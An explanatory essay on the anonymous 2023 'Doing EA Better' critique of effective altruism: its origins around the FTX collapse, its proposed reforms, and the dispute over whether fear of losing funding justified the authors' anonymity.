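# "Doing EA Better" (January 2023): how an anonymous critique of effective altruism came about, and the dispute over its anonymity

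## How the post came to be written, and what FTX had to do with it

*Doing EA Better* is a critique of the effective altruism movement that about ten of its members published on the movement's main discussion site on 17 January 2023. It is more than 20,000 words long. The authors called themselves ConcernedEAs and withheld their names, mostly for fear of losing funding. Two months earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, had gone bankrupt. The authors wrote in their preamble that the crisis had "significantly strengthened" their arguments, but most of those arguments were older than the crisis, and readers disagreed about how much the two were connected.

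### The movement and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members, "EAs", try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It grew out of evaluating charities, and part of it still works on global poverty and animal welfare. Another part works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential), for instance from AI or engineered pandemics. Many people in this part hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews in which Cowen, an economist, said it was an interesting historical and sociological question how fears of AI destroying civilisation came to be in the same movement as the fight against malaria.

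The movement is small. "Doing EA Better" refers to "a few thousand people" and does not say how many of them work on existential risk, or on AI in particular. Members of the movement argue with one another on the EA Forum, a public site where readers vote posts and comments up or down.

Existential-risk work in EA depends largely on grants from inside the movement, because other funders seldom pay for it. In January 2023 the largest funder inside the movement was Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. John Halstead, a researcher who has written on climate change and who answered the post at length in the comments, put the money at stake there at roughly $10 billion. "Doing EA Better" says that almost every EA organisation started or grew with Open Philanthropy's money. It mentions more than $14 million for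 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and close to $100 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's spending on global catastrophes went to AI and engineered pandemics.

For most of 2022, EA had a second major funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had committed his wealth to EA, and from February he financed the FTX Future Fund, where a small team under Nick Beckstead made grants intended to benefit the long-term future. "Doing EA Better" calls the role of Open Philanthropy and FTX in many areas of existential-risk work "almost hegemonic". *How could we have avoided this*, a Forum post written after FTX collapsed, says members knew beforehand that Bankman-Fried's wealth made up a very high proportion of the movement's total.

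### From private worries to publication

Some of the authors say they first became worried in 2017. The conversations that led to the post took place in the summer of 2022. They say each of them had reached most of the criticisms alone before learning in private conversations that others shared them. They turned these conversations into a dozen or so bullet points, and had written most of the text by the time FTX failed.

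In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reporters found that the company had used customers' money to cover risky bets at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's whole team resigned. *My reaction to FTX*, whose writer had waited to hear from that team first, called it "grossly immoral" to trade with depositors' funds without telling them. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

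The next scandal broke in the second week of January 2023. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose writings did much to found the study of existential risk, published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people. Many EAs thought the apology almost as bad as the email, others defended him, and by 12 January long responses were going up on the Forum. The authors had completed their final draft on the very day the story broke. (At least, they add in a footnote, it was supposed to be the final draft.)

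A third controversy immediately followed, this time over the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark that works to lower extinction risk. The institute faced reports that it had offered $100,000 to a foundation behind a far-right Swedish online newspaper linked to Tegmark's brother. It replied that it had eventually rejected the application and never paid. The authors barely mentioned Bostrom or the institute in "Doing EA Better" and promised a separate post on them in about a week.

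The Bostrom and Future of Life Institute affairs were part of the background when people read the post, but they contributed almost nothing to its argument. FTX's influence is harder to judge. The drafting dates come from the authors themselves, although the text contains some evidence of its age. In a footnote about Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an EA charity had bought for conferences, they mention that a long Forum debate about the purchase, which happened in December 2022, had taken place since they first wrote the passage. They also explain that they had felt for some time that silence would be irresponsible, and that they published in January 2023 because they thought people were most likely to take their concerns seriously then.

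### The people behind it

Almost everything publicly known about the group comes from its own account. About ten people contributed. Most of them work on existential risk, several on AI risk, and several had only recently taken up the subject, although they claim "collective decades" in the movement. Many have backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, and they think it is no coincidence that people with that training noticed the problems they describe. A sceptic could reply that these are also the disciplines they want EA to hire from and listen to.

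Nobody paid them for the post. Most had precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings while they applied for more funding, so they depended, or hoped to depend, on the funders they were criticising. Their position was worse than usual because Open Philanthropy had paused most new longtermist funding commitments after FTX failed. It announced the end of the pause only on 30 January, thirteen days after the post went up.

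The authors describe themselves as committed effective altruists, and many of them are sympathetic to longtermism. Yet when they recommend seeking out dissidents who left EA in disappointment or were pushed out for unorthodox views, they note that a couple of them are such dissidents themselves. Some contributors thought that parts of the text went too far and others that it did not go far enough, and the authors tell readers that one can strongly reject some of the critiques and accept the rest. It is therefore hard to say what they believe as a group on any single point, which is a reason to test the link with FTX claim by claim.

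### What the collapse is evidence for

"Doing EA Better" opens its first main section, on how EA as a community forms its beliefs, with a quotation from Tyler Cowen's November 2022 Marginal Revolution post, *A simple point about existential risk*. Cowen argued that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund's own existence, though no one could have been closer to it. He was therefore sceptical of their ability to predict existential risk in general, where the systems are far more complex and distant. He would rather put money into talent and good institutions than into fine-tuning predictions.

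Halstead called this "one of the more daft points" a serious person had made about the crash. He objected that the argument used "existential risk" in two completely different senses, one about the extinction of humanity or something roughly as bad, the other about whether a particular organisation survives. He said EAs had spent enormous numbers of hours on extinction and applied quite different standards to it than to FTX. Another commenter cited a parody by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a journalist asks why anyone should trust a climatologist's forecasts for 2200 when the climatologist failed to predict the mass shooting that wounded him.

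The parody is funny but a bit too easy on the fund. A mass shooting has nothing to do with climatology, but the Future Fund's staff did claim some skill in thinking about risk and the long term. One commenter suggested that a fairer comparison would be a climate organisation that builds its headquarters on a flood plain and buys no insurance. After a flood, people would rightly think less of its judgement. The commenter lowered their opinion of EA for this reason, though not massively.

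Another example from the comments helps show how far it should fall. Suppose a forecaster warns of a new pandemic, "pigeon flu", and the technical argument is too hard for you to follow, so you have to go by track record. If the forecaster had been badly wrong about Covid, Ebola and SARS, that would be damning. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would matter less, and a dismal ranking in a video game would matter very little. The commenter considered the FTX miss about as serious as the mistakes in the statistics paper. It is embarrassing and counts against general competence, but it is not a failed forecast of the kind of event in question. This seems about right, and it supports only a much weaker version of Cowen's inference than the one he gave.

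A better argument would be that FTX shows EAs can miss dangers entirely, not that they misjudge the probabilities of dangers they have already identified. Both sides provide support for this. One defender of EA pointed out that nobody in the movement had made a bad forecast about FTX, because the question never came up and nobody had made a forecast at all. "Doing EA Better" likewise says its authors know of no EA who put a probability on an FTX collapse, and observes that you cannot put a probability on something you have not thought of. EAs had not ignored the possibility of unforeseen dangers. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human-made causes at about 1 in 30. FTX gives some reason to wonder whether such a figure is high enough, but hardly any reason to revise what EAs say about pandemics or AI.

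ConcernedEAs replied to Halstead that the two kinds of risk are connected, because the overall level of existential risk presumably depends on how much research goes into it, and the crash had clearly cut that research. They added that a simple exercise in mapping the movement's dependencies would have revealed the exposure. One way to do this is to list the organisations and projects, link each to its funders, and ask what would happen to the others if one funder disappeared. Another is to imagine that the research programme has collapsed and work back to what could have caused it. Neither version requires anyone to suspect fraud, since a fall in the price of cryptocurrencies would have done much of the same damage to the movement's budget.

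The first half of this reply is true, since a fund's bankruptcy can slightly raise the risk of extinction by stopping research. But that doesn't support Cowen's argument, because forecasting bankruptcies and forecasting extinction may still take different skills. Halstead made much the same point in his second answer. He said everyone already agreed that EAs had done a bad job of governing and managing the risks of working with Bankman-Fried, but that this had no bearing on whether they assess existential risk correctly.

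The second half is stronger, though it too met an objection. A commenter could not see how foresight would have saved any research, because if EAs had turned down FTX's money, they would have had none of it, rather than having it briefly. This is correct about the total sum, but it leaves out how a sudden stop affects people who have taken jobs or started projects because they were promised a grant. It also leaves out the damage beyond the fund's own grantees, such as the inquiry that the Charity Commission for England and Wales opened into Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of EA's central organisations. Somebody who had taken the dependency seriously could have accepted the money and still planned for its end, by holding reserves or by associating the movement less closely with the donor.

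A map would not have told people much that was new to them, since they already knew whose money it was. *How could we have avoided this* also mentions that about half of Alameda's staff had left at one time, and that one EA, Peter Wildeford, had noted a possible reputational risk six months before the post. A 2022 entry in an EA criticism contest had warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, with Bankman-Fried as an example. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later TIME investigation, people had warned prominent EAs about his conduct and appetite for risk years before the collapse. If so, the problem was less a failure to predict trouble than how warnings were handled. That would support the authors' complaints about unaccountable leadership more than it would support the Cowen passage they open with.

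It is hard to be more certain than this. In April 2024, *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* reported, citing staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism and others, that nobody had carried out a general investigation of the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried and that none was planned. One person involved in the early response attributed this mostly to lack of time and logistical difficulties, not to a wish to protect reputations.

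"Doing EA Better" makes a good case about money. It said that EA's projects depended on the fortunes of a handful of people in two closely connected industries, technology and cryptocurrency, and one of those people, Bankman-Fried, went to prison. It also makes a fair case about deference. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had interviewed Bankman-Fried for three and a half hours, and people in the movement often asked for his views on subjects from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction, according to the post, was having made a lot of money.

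The FTX collapse lends less support to the claim that EAs' similar backgrounds give them blind spots. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital also missed the fraud, and a mistake that EAs shared with much of the financial world is weak evidence of anything peculiar to EAs. But EAs had been around Bankman-Fried for longer than most investors and knew some of the people who had left Alameda, so one could reasonably have expected more of them. "Doing EA Better" also questions putting numbers on beliefs, argues that EA gives AI too much emphasis, and proposes that assemblies of members make decisions. The collapse doesn't test these views, because FTX could have gone bankrupt whether or not they are right.

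Halstead's wider complaint was that people had mostly used FTX's collapse to argue for things unrelated to it. He thought Cowen was really promoting "neoliberal progress" and "Doing EA Better" was really promoting "left wing environmentalism". ConcernedEAs answered that few of them would accept the second label, that the vast majority of their claims had nothing to do with it, and that they had "overwhelmingly" written the post before the crash. If their dates are right, they did not invent an agenda to suit the occasion, but most of their argument also did not draw on FTX, which was what Halstead had complained about.

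## What the post contains and how it was published

*Doing EA Better* has about 20,000 words and 81 footnotes. The Forum's estimated reading time was 84 minutes, and one commenter could not remember seeing one that high there before. The post has a five-point summary near the top, a short summary at the start of every section, and a list of proposed reforms at the end. An "intermission" before the last of the three main parts, which is about power, consists of the lyrics of a Chumbawamba song about a radical councillor who, ten years later, has dropped his old ideas and has "a fine career".

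### The three parts

The first part, "Epistemics", has eight sections on how EAs form and check their beliefs. Its main claim is that EA works hard to make individuals more rational, but a group's judgement depends more on who is in it and whether they feel able to speak up. The authors think EAs are too alike and too deferential. They call the typical member "Sam", a white man in his twenties or thirties with a degree in something like philosophy or computer science from an elite university, and admit that the description fits several of them "eerily well". They say funders and employers keep the movement this way by selecting for "value-alignment", which in theory means sharing EA's aims but in practice means accepting a package of views that includes utilitarianism, longtermism and the habit of putting probabilities on everything.

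"Doing EA Better" said that diversity helps "along essentially all dimensions". John Halstead objected that some of the research points the other way, and that people who make this claim seldom ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists. ConcernedEAs conceded that the phrase was "sloppy writing" but stood by their reading of the research. The concession matters more than it appears to, because if only some kinds of diversity improve a group's thinking, ConcernedEAs need to show that EA lacks those kinds.

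The most concrete example in this part of "Doing EA Better" is the Forum's own voting system. Users with more karma cast weightier votes, some worth 10 or even 16 times as much as other people's, and the Forum hides comments that score too low. A comment could stand at −5 after 15 votes because two senior users took off nine points each while thirteen other people added one each. A newcomer would probably assume that ten people disliked it and five liked it. "Doing EA Better" argues for one person, one vote. It shows that a couple of senior users can get a comment hidden even when most voters liked it, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

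"Expertise & Rigour", the second part, has five sections. It argues that EAs treat informal blog posts by prominent members as settled knowledge while ignoring whole disciplines that have studied similar problems for decades. One of these is disaster risk reduction, where students learn early to separate hazards, such as floods, from vulnerabilities, such as flimsy houses on low ground. Fixing those houses helps against storms too. EAs who work on existential risk mostly estimate how likely each hazard, such as AI or an engineered pandemic, is to cause a catastrophe and then work on each separately. According to the post, disaster researchers gave up this approach long ago because reducing vulnerability also protects people against dangers nobody has thought of.

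This is one of the better arguments in the post because it names a specific alternative and gives a reason to prefer it. It is less clear whether the argument applies to extinction. Disaster researchers learned from events that left survivors, and there may be dangers that no amount of sturdiness would protect against. The authors accept that tackling a hazard directly may sometimes be best, but they want a detailed assessment first.

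They also accuse EAs of choosing experts to suit their conclusions. They say EAs cite Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, when he warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but ignore or even pillory earth-system scientists such as Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström when they give the same warning in their own field. Halstead answered that his views on climate agreed with those of climate economists, the one group that tries to add up the total costs. The authors replied that economic models are weakest in the extreme scenarios that matter here.

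The last section of this part applies the same thinking to grants. It distinguishes an optimal allocation, which is the best one if the funder's information is right, from a robust allocation, which stays close to the best even if much of that information is wrong. "Doing EA Better" accepts optimising spending on malaria, where the evidence is good, but considers it reckless to do the same for existential risk.

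"Governance & Power" has only three sections. It argues that a handful of people control EA's money and decisions, that ordinary members cannot remove them, and that the movement's priorities suit its technology donors "suspiciously well". Halstead thought the last point was wrong, because most technology billionaires give to other causes and many EAs would like to slow AI down, which would hurt investors.

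"Doing EA Better" puts the most emphasis on the example of Twitter. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, had tried to arrange for Bankman-Fried to join Elon Musk in buying the company. The post argues that the deal would have taken large sums from other EA projects, and that apparently two men decided on it alone. It raises the question of what an assembly of members would have decided. An assembly might well have rejected the deal, but Bankman-Fried still controlled the money, and a vote would have bound him only if he had agreed to be bound. The case shows more about MacAskill, who was using his standing in the movement without having to answer to its members.

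### The reform list

The post lists its proposed reforms in well over a hundred bullet points, divided into six groups. Some are general advice that hardly anyone would oppose ("EAs should practise epistemic modesty"), while others would dismantle the movement's main institutions. Many have deadlines, which the authors describe as rough estimates meant to make the proposals concrete.

| Group | One of its proposals | Deadline |
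|---|---|---|
| Critique | Hold a public conference on reform that any EA can attend | 6 months |
| Epistemics | Give all Forum users equal votes | 3 months |
| Expertise & Rigour | Rely on peer-reviewed research for important decisions | None |
| Funding & Employment | Halve each institution's reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires | 5 years |
| Governance & Hierarchy | Make decisions on strategy, funding and hiring policy democratically | 3 years |
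| Transparency & Ethics | Protect whistleblowers in EA organisations | 6 months |

Italics mark ideas that the authors adapted or, in their words, "outright stole" from Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had earlier published her own list of structural reforms. They warn that the edited versions do not necessarily represent her views. Asterisks mark the seven proposals they are less sure of. These include a suggestion that EA look into the pros and cons of appointing an ombudsman, but not the proposal to democratise every EA institution within three years.

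"Doing EA Better" sets out only a few of its proposals in stages, including Cremer's plan for making grant decisions collectively. Funders would begin with a "safe" cause area and set aside several small pots of money, each with its own way of deciding, such as a rotating panel or a group chosen by lot. Whatever the method, people would first collect and weigh the arguments in public, with subject experts always involved, and then vote. They could use a simple majority or quadratic voting, in which each person gets a set number of credits and uses the square of the number of votes they cast for a project. Somebody with 100 credits could cast ten votes for one project, or five votes for each of four. Meanwhile, a random sample of EAs would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. Within five years, all EA funding decisions would be collective.

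Halstead objected to the end point of this process, arguing that if members controlled Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion, a great many people would suddenly want to count as members. Another commenter predicted that whoever ran the voter registration would end up controlling the money. The authors replied that voters might have to qualify, for instance by working at an EA organisation or keeping a giving pledge for some years, and that few people would fake years of commitment for a slim chance of a seat in a randomly drawn assembly. This answer is fair for an assembly drawn by lot but weaker if every member has a vote.

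Small pots would avoid the problem at first, because nobody would infiltrate a movement to steer a few thousand pounds. But that also means a successful pilot would be little evidence of how the system would cope with billions. The list doesn't define success either. In a later exchange with a sceptic who worried about organised vote-rigging, ConcernedEAs asked him what his criteria would be. Halstead had suggested letting members run one of the movement's existing funds and seeing whether anyone donated to it, though he said he wouldn't donate himself. His test would measure donors' confidence rather than the quality of the grants, but a lack of donations would at least count as a failure.

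### What the authors asked of readers, and what they got

"Doing EA Better" asked readers to vote on whether the post was a useful contribution, whatever they thought of its arguments, and to discuss its broad criticisms without getting drawn into "hyper-specific debates" about single examples. The first request made sense because the Forum let people record agreement separately from approval on comments, but gave posts only one score.

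The second request is harder to defend. A broad claim about a movement rests on examples, and readers who are asked not to dispute those examples have little left to test, especially since the authors said they could not provide citations for some of their experiences. They offered more detail where anonymity allowed. Many commenters ignored the request, and one long thread discussed only the Tyler Cowen quotation.

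Several readers thought the format had hurt the argument. One called the post a "grab-bag" of loosely connected suggestions, some of which contradicted each other. This commenter argued that EA organisations that hired outside experts over committed EAs and then let the staff run things might soon stop being EA organisations. Another reader replied that an organisation could screen applicants for commitment or adopt only one of the two reforms. The first commenter would have preferred fewer proposals, argued in more depth and with more attention to counterarguments. Buck Shlegeris, a former grantmaker, also wanted more about trade-offs. Someone else described much of the good-faith criticism as "almost a carbon copy" of the winning entries in the previous year's EA criticism contest. "Doing EA Better" never claimed that all its ideas were new, and it credited Cremer openly, but readers who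 knew the contest had to go through a lot of familiar material to find the ideas that were new to them.

Other readers defended the post, or at least argued for reading it more generously. One said that most people will find something to dislike in anything this long, and preferred to ask what was helpful in it. Another thought EAs often hold criticism of their movement to a higher standard of rigour than they apply elsewhere. When some complained that the reforms would make EA just another left-wing organisation, a commenter answered that a proposal can be right even if it makes EA less distinctive.

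A day after publication, Young (2023) opened a thread titled *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, where each comment would contain one possible change, so that people could vote on each change rather than on the post as a whole. He noted that the post's reforms sat in a long list at the bottom, and thought that the people who run EA would be more likely to act if they had less to read and a clear signal of what the community wanted. His thread scored 46 points.

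### The post and its extracts

Another commenter said the post would have been much better as a series, so that people could vote on the parts separately. The authors had planned a series, but as a follow-up to the full text. They published six extracts between 25 January and 8 March 2023. In the first, they reported that "very high-profile members of the movement" had emailed them, and praised these members for being willing to discuss concrete actions.

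The main post has 261 points and 383 comments. Ten other posts from that January scored higher, the top one with 641 points, but each drew fewer than half as many comments. The six extracts scored 9, 14, 3, 22, 8 and 9 points, for a total of 65.

The extracts' scores suggest that cutting up the old text was not enough to restart the discussion. A different writer's post, which developed a related idea, external peer review of grant applications, reached 50 points. The scores don't show that a series would have failed, because the extracts repeated text that people had already had the chance to read and vote on, and they came out after the first excitement had passed. Nor do they show how many people agreed with the authors, since votes differ in weight and the authors had asked people not to vote on agreement.

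One reader made this point in a comment on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, the extract of 24 February. The reader wrote that if some of the authors sympathised with left-wing critiques of EA, it was up to them to start the debate about whether those critiques were right, instead of urging EAs to be more open to them in general. The authors had said they were splitting up the post to encourage this sort of direct debate, but the extracts contained few new arguments.

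ConcernedEAs had also promised two new posts. One was about the Bostrom and Future of Life Institute affairs, and they wrote in the January extract that it would take longer than the week they had first given. The other was to cover EA's links to reactionary thought, which they had confined to a footnote for fear that a full section would cause an uproar and distract from everything else. Neither post seems to have appeared. The Forum's list of posts that link to the original runs into 2026 and includes neither, and the ConcernedEAs account page shows only the one series. That series appears to have ended with the extract of 8 March, without reaching the last section of the first part, which is about the Forum's voting system.

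## The authors' reasons for staying anonymous

ConcernedEAs explained their anonymity in two adjacent sections of *Doing EA Better*, one on the kinds of criticism that EAs welcome and the other titled "Why do critical EAs have to use pseudonyms?" They argued that EAs like small corrections, but that anyone who criticises the movement's basic beliefs or its leading people risks their income.

### Deep and shallow critique

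The authors call a critique shallow if it proposes technical adjustments within beliefs that EAs already accept, such as rating some intervention 12% higher. Shallow critiques usually use the movement's own vocabulary and don't require readers to rethink much. A deep critique implies that EAs are doing something fundamental wrong, which may mean that people have spent years on a mistake. Its writer may also criticise powerful figures, sound like an outsider, or start from politics other than the broadly liberal, technocratic kind popular in EA.

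These are features that critiques "often" have, not conditions they must meet, and the authors invite readers to suggest a better scheme. Such loose definitions make it hard to classify a critique that is deep in one respect and shallow in another. Halstead tested them with a critique of his own. He and Hauke Hillebrandt had criticised GiveWell, the charity evaluator that many EAs rely on when they give to global health, and had claimed that most of the money EAs had spent was "highly suboptimal". Halstead thought this counted as deep by the authors' definition, and said people had rewarded him for it because they thought the arguments were good.

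It is hard to deny that Halstead and Hillebrandt's criticism was deep, since they claimed that a movement devoted to spending money well had spent most of it badly. But they wrote as insiders, argued in terms of cost-effectiveness, and wanted more work on economic growth in poor countries, which is far from an attack on capitalism.

ConcernedEAs replied that Halstead was not in the best position to judge, because he was a well-known, orthodox researcher at a core EA organisation. He answered that he no longer worked at one. ConcernedEAs conceded that their definition may have neglected the critic's seniority. Adding seniority doesn't seem like the right fix, because it is a fact about the critic rather than the critique. If a critique stops counting as deep whenever its author is warmly received, the claim that EAs resist deep critiques can't be proved false. It would be better to define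 depth by content and make the narrower claim that EAs will listen to a fundamental criticism from someone they trust, in terms they already use, and have less patience with anyone else.

That is probably true of most communities, as the authors accept, but they think that EA has "a particularly large problem". They don't compare it with any other group. The writer of a blog called Ineffective Altruism did, and came to the opposite view. He reported that EAs regularly invited him to speak, read his criticisms from start to finish, and reacted more openly than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. He added that he had sometimes felt frightened, and that he didn't want to speak for critics in other positions.

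### The argument from funding

The authors' case for anonymity rests on four premises:

1. Work in EA depends on money from a few funders.
2. The people who award grants hold similar views and know one another, so a bad reputation with one of them reaches the rest.
3. Publishing a deep critique lowers a person's chance of getting a grant.
4. Funders sincerely promise not to penalise critics, but applicants cannot rely on the promise.

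If all of this is true, people who live on grants do best to keep quiet or hide their names.

The claim that EA depends on a few funders is the easiest part to accept. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the only very large funder left inside the movement after FTX collapsed. Current figures for its share of EA funding are hard to find, and the situation may be changing. In December 2025 a Forum member called jenn wrote *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, which expected a wave of donations from people who had grown rich in the AI industry, particularly at Anthropic. More donors should make each critic less dependent on any one of them. But a commenter worried that EAs might stop arguing for a pause in AI development to avoid irritating donors with stakes in AI companies. Another doubted that the money would pass through the movement at all, because other billionaires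 who give to EA causes, such as Moskovitz and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, had kept control of their own giving.

The same discussion contains some odd evidence about how donors affect people. After the crash, Bankman-Fried had no money left to give or withhold, but one commenter who had talked to him reported not wanting to insult him even then, in case Bankman-Fried one day regained his influence.

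Ozzie Gooen had done some funding work and knew many of EA's funders personally. In a February 2023 Forum post, *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, he wrote that there were only a few funders and that they seemed "highly correlated in opinion". He added that to people who don't know them well, upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position in the movement. Gooen respected most of them, but they still made him very nervous.

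ConcernedEAs stress that word will spread, but grantmakers who think alike could each turn down the same person without discussing them. An applicant would not notice the difference, though it affects the remedy, because a rule against gossip would not change shared judgement.

Some evidence suggests that people at the centre of EA considered keeping records on others. Cremer's Vox essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes a leaked draft from 2019 in which staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to score people who attended its conferences on qualities including IQ and "being value-aligned", and to share the list with 80,000 Hours. The person behind the draft told Cremer that the measure had not survived. When the essay was shared on the Forum, one commenter compared the scheme to the contact databases that companies and charities commonly keep, but another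 doubted that those usually contain estimates of IQ (Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*). The draft was about finding recruits and donors, not awarding grants, although a critic might well have scored badly on value-alignment.

The claim that people lose grants for making deep critiques has the least evidence. ConcernedEAs say that few heterodox projects get money, and that they have several times seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not value-aligned enough, but they name no cases. A shortage of funded heterodox projects could also mean that few people propose them or that the proposals are weak. People with such projects may also have followed ConcernedEAs' own advice that it is "rational for you to put it aside". The most direct testimony is a message Cremer quotes in her essay, from someone who had tried pointing out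 problems and found that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". Readers don't know who wrote the message or who made the decision.

The authors are more convincing when they say that assurances cannot settle the matter. They say they are sure that funders who promise to value pluralism are telling the truth. But a sincere grantmaker can still, a year later, find a critic's proposal slightly less convincing than it would otherwise have seemed, and the critic sees only a rejection. Gooen noted that EA funders very rarely criticise organisations in public, and that they mainly signal that a project is bad by not funding it. Neither a rejected critic nor an honest funder can therefore show whether the criticism was the reason.

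### "Democratising Risk" and the Sven Rone entry

The authors' main example is *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper by Cremer and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. It also called for a fair process for deciding which risks to take, because people reasonably disagree about that.

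Cremer and Kemp considered publishing their paper anonymously but decided to sign it. When it came out, they said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical, and the published text was version 28. They reported that senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and had told them in private that criticising central figures could cut people off from EA money. Cremer adds in her essay that some EAs thought the institutions she and Kemp worked for might vanish, and that others complained the paper wasn't "loving enough".

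The pressure in this account came from colleagues who were guessing what funders would do. Cremer and Kemp wrote at the time that they did not know whether the guess was right. Their account is good evidence that fear of funders affected how people behaved, including senior people who had whole institutions to keep running, but not that any funder would have punished them.

The response was more like indifference than punishment. MacAskill replied on the Forum that the story pained him, and offered to fund in-depth critical work on longtermism or help find others who would. Forum users left 253 comments. Cremer later spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for her reforms and says she got EAs to adopt none of them. ConcernedEAs likewise complain that leaders called the paper valuable and then hardly discussed its contents. Such indifference could well discourage a critic from spending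 a year on a paper, but it isn't a reason to hide one's name. A better reason is in the dozen private messages Cremer received from EAs. Some thanked her for speaking up, and one writer confessed to having been "too cowardly" to post about the issue.

The post's other example is the 2022 contest entry "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", which had warned against taking cryptocurrency billionaires' money. Its author used the pseudonym Sven Rone for fear of damage to their career, and the essay won nothing. According to *Doing EA Better*, a commenter who gave well-evidenced reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried got so many downvotes that they eventually deleted the comment.

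In a footnote, ConcernedEAs say of Rone's essay, "They were right". But being right about FTX doesn't show that the judges passed over the essay because it was a deep critique, since most contest entries win nothing. When one reader asked for a single high-quality deep critique that EAs had neglected, another named Rone's. The first thought it would have done better with less about conflicts of interest as a concept and more about cryptocurrency being bad, but the second had found it perfectly concrete. In another footnote, ConcernedEAs admit that they have "no idea" how far worries about funding influenced Rone, and call the case an illustration, "not a pillar of our argument". The case shows that one person was afraid and that one warning went unheeded, but not that the fear was justified.

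### How common the fear is

Evan Gaensbauer, who had been in the movement for a decade, warned of a culture of fear eleven months before ConcernedEAs did. In *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, Gaensbauer (2022) described asking a friend to imagine someone telling an EA organisation that 60% of its work could not be better and 20% needed small tweaks, and merely asking about the reasons for the rest. The friend thought the person might get away with this, "but it would be hard".

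Many who replied did not recognise the movement Gaensbauer described. One had never come across the problem. Another offered to bet at 1:10 odds that, if he wrote the five articles he was holding back, none would have a negative score a week later unless the arguments were bad. A third asked what "hard" meant, saying that an organisation that won't change its policies is much less worrying than one that withholds jobs from critics. A fourth had encountered apathy several times and thought it far more common than hostility.

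Replies like these can mislead, because the people who reply under their usual names are those who feel free to speak. A commenter on Gooen's post said people with power make a similar mistake when they hear frank disagreement from colleagues who mostly agree with them and conclude that everyone feels free to disagree. He also said he talked to lots of people who found longtermism implausible and had decided, rationally in his view, to keep it to themselves. ConcernedEAs found several more people in the comments on their own post who said they had kept quiet about particular issues for fear of losing access to funding and EA spaces.

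A fair number of people fear the consequences of criticising major EA organisations, though a fair number of others have never noticed any reason to. A commenter on Gaensbauer's post wanted surveys to ask how many EAs have this fear and why, but nobody seems to have published such a figure.

### Halstead's objections

Halstead asked which major critiques, apart from the Cremer and Kemp paper, had been published under pseudonyms or had caused their writers to suffer. ConcernedEAs offered their own post as an example. Halstead called this "somewhat self-fulfilling", since anyone can adopt a pseudonym and then cite it as proof that critics need pseudonyms. He also didn't think it was rational for ConcernedEAs to hide their names, because he believed they wouldn't face censure for rational arguments and would eventually have to tell people what they thought anyway.

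He was right that the pseudonym doesn't prove the authors were in danger. But it suggests they were worried, since it would be strange to give up public credit for a great deal of unpaid work otherwise.

Halstead also said he had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp had been treated as they described. Cremer and Kemp did not name the scholars who, they say, tried to stop the paper, but they put their own names to a specific account that more than 20 reviewers could contradict. Their account isn't proof, but it should count for more than an anonymous complaint.

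Halstead disputed the suggestion that only senior people could safely criticise EA. He pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in his view had "richly" profited from criticising EA views on economic growth when Aschenbrenner was about a teenager. He also mentioned a recent post, by authors he had never heard of, that used interest rates to question EA research on when advanced AI will arrive and got a lot of support. These cases show that critics can be young or unknown and still be well received. But both critiques were economic arguments about questions that EAs already cared about, so they have the same weakness as the GiveWell case. A better counterexample would be an unknown critic who attacked the movement's leaders or politics in an outsider's language and got a grant the following year.

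ConcernedEAs also replied that a chilling effect, meaning silence caused by fear of consequences, stops people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to". This is true, but there would also be few examples if EAs had nothing to fear and few deep criticisms to make, so the lack of examples doesn't support either side.

Other data could test whether funding makes EAs hold back criticism. An anonymous survey could ask EAs whether they had withheld a criticism in the past year, what it was about and what they thought would happen if they published it. If funding is the cause, people who live on EA grants should report this more often than people with similar opinions and outside incomes. Researchers could also check whether people who leave the movement or find a permanent job elsewhere then publish criticisms they had withheld.

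Neither method would show whether funders retaliate. To find out, someone would need records of grant applications, including rejected ones, to compare applicants who had published deep critiques with others whose proposals outside reviewers rated equally good. Even this would cover only critics who had dared to speak, who may have had the least to fear. Funders hold the records, and the independent evaluation of grantmaking that *Doing EA Better* proposed to have within six months could have included the comparison.

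### Why a small risk is enough

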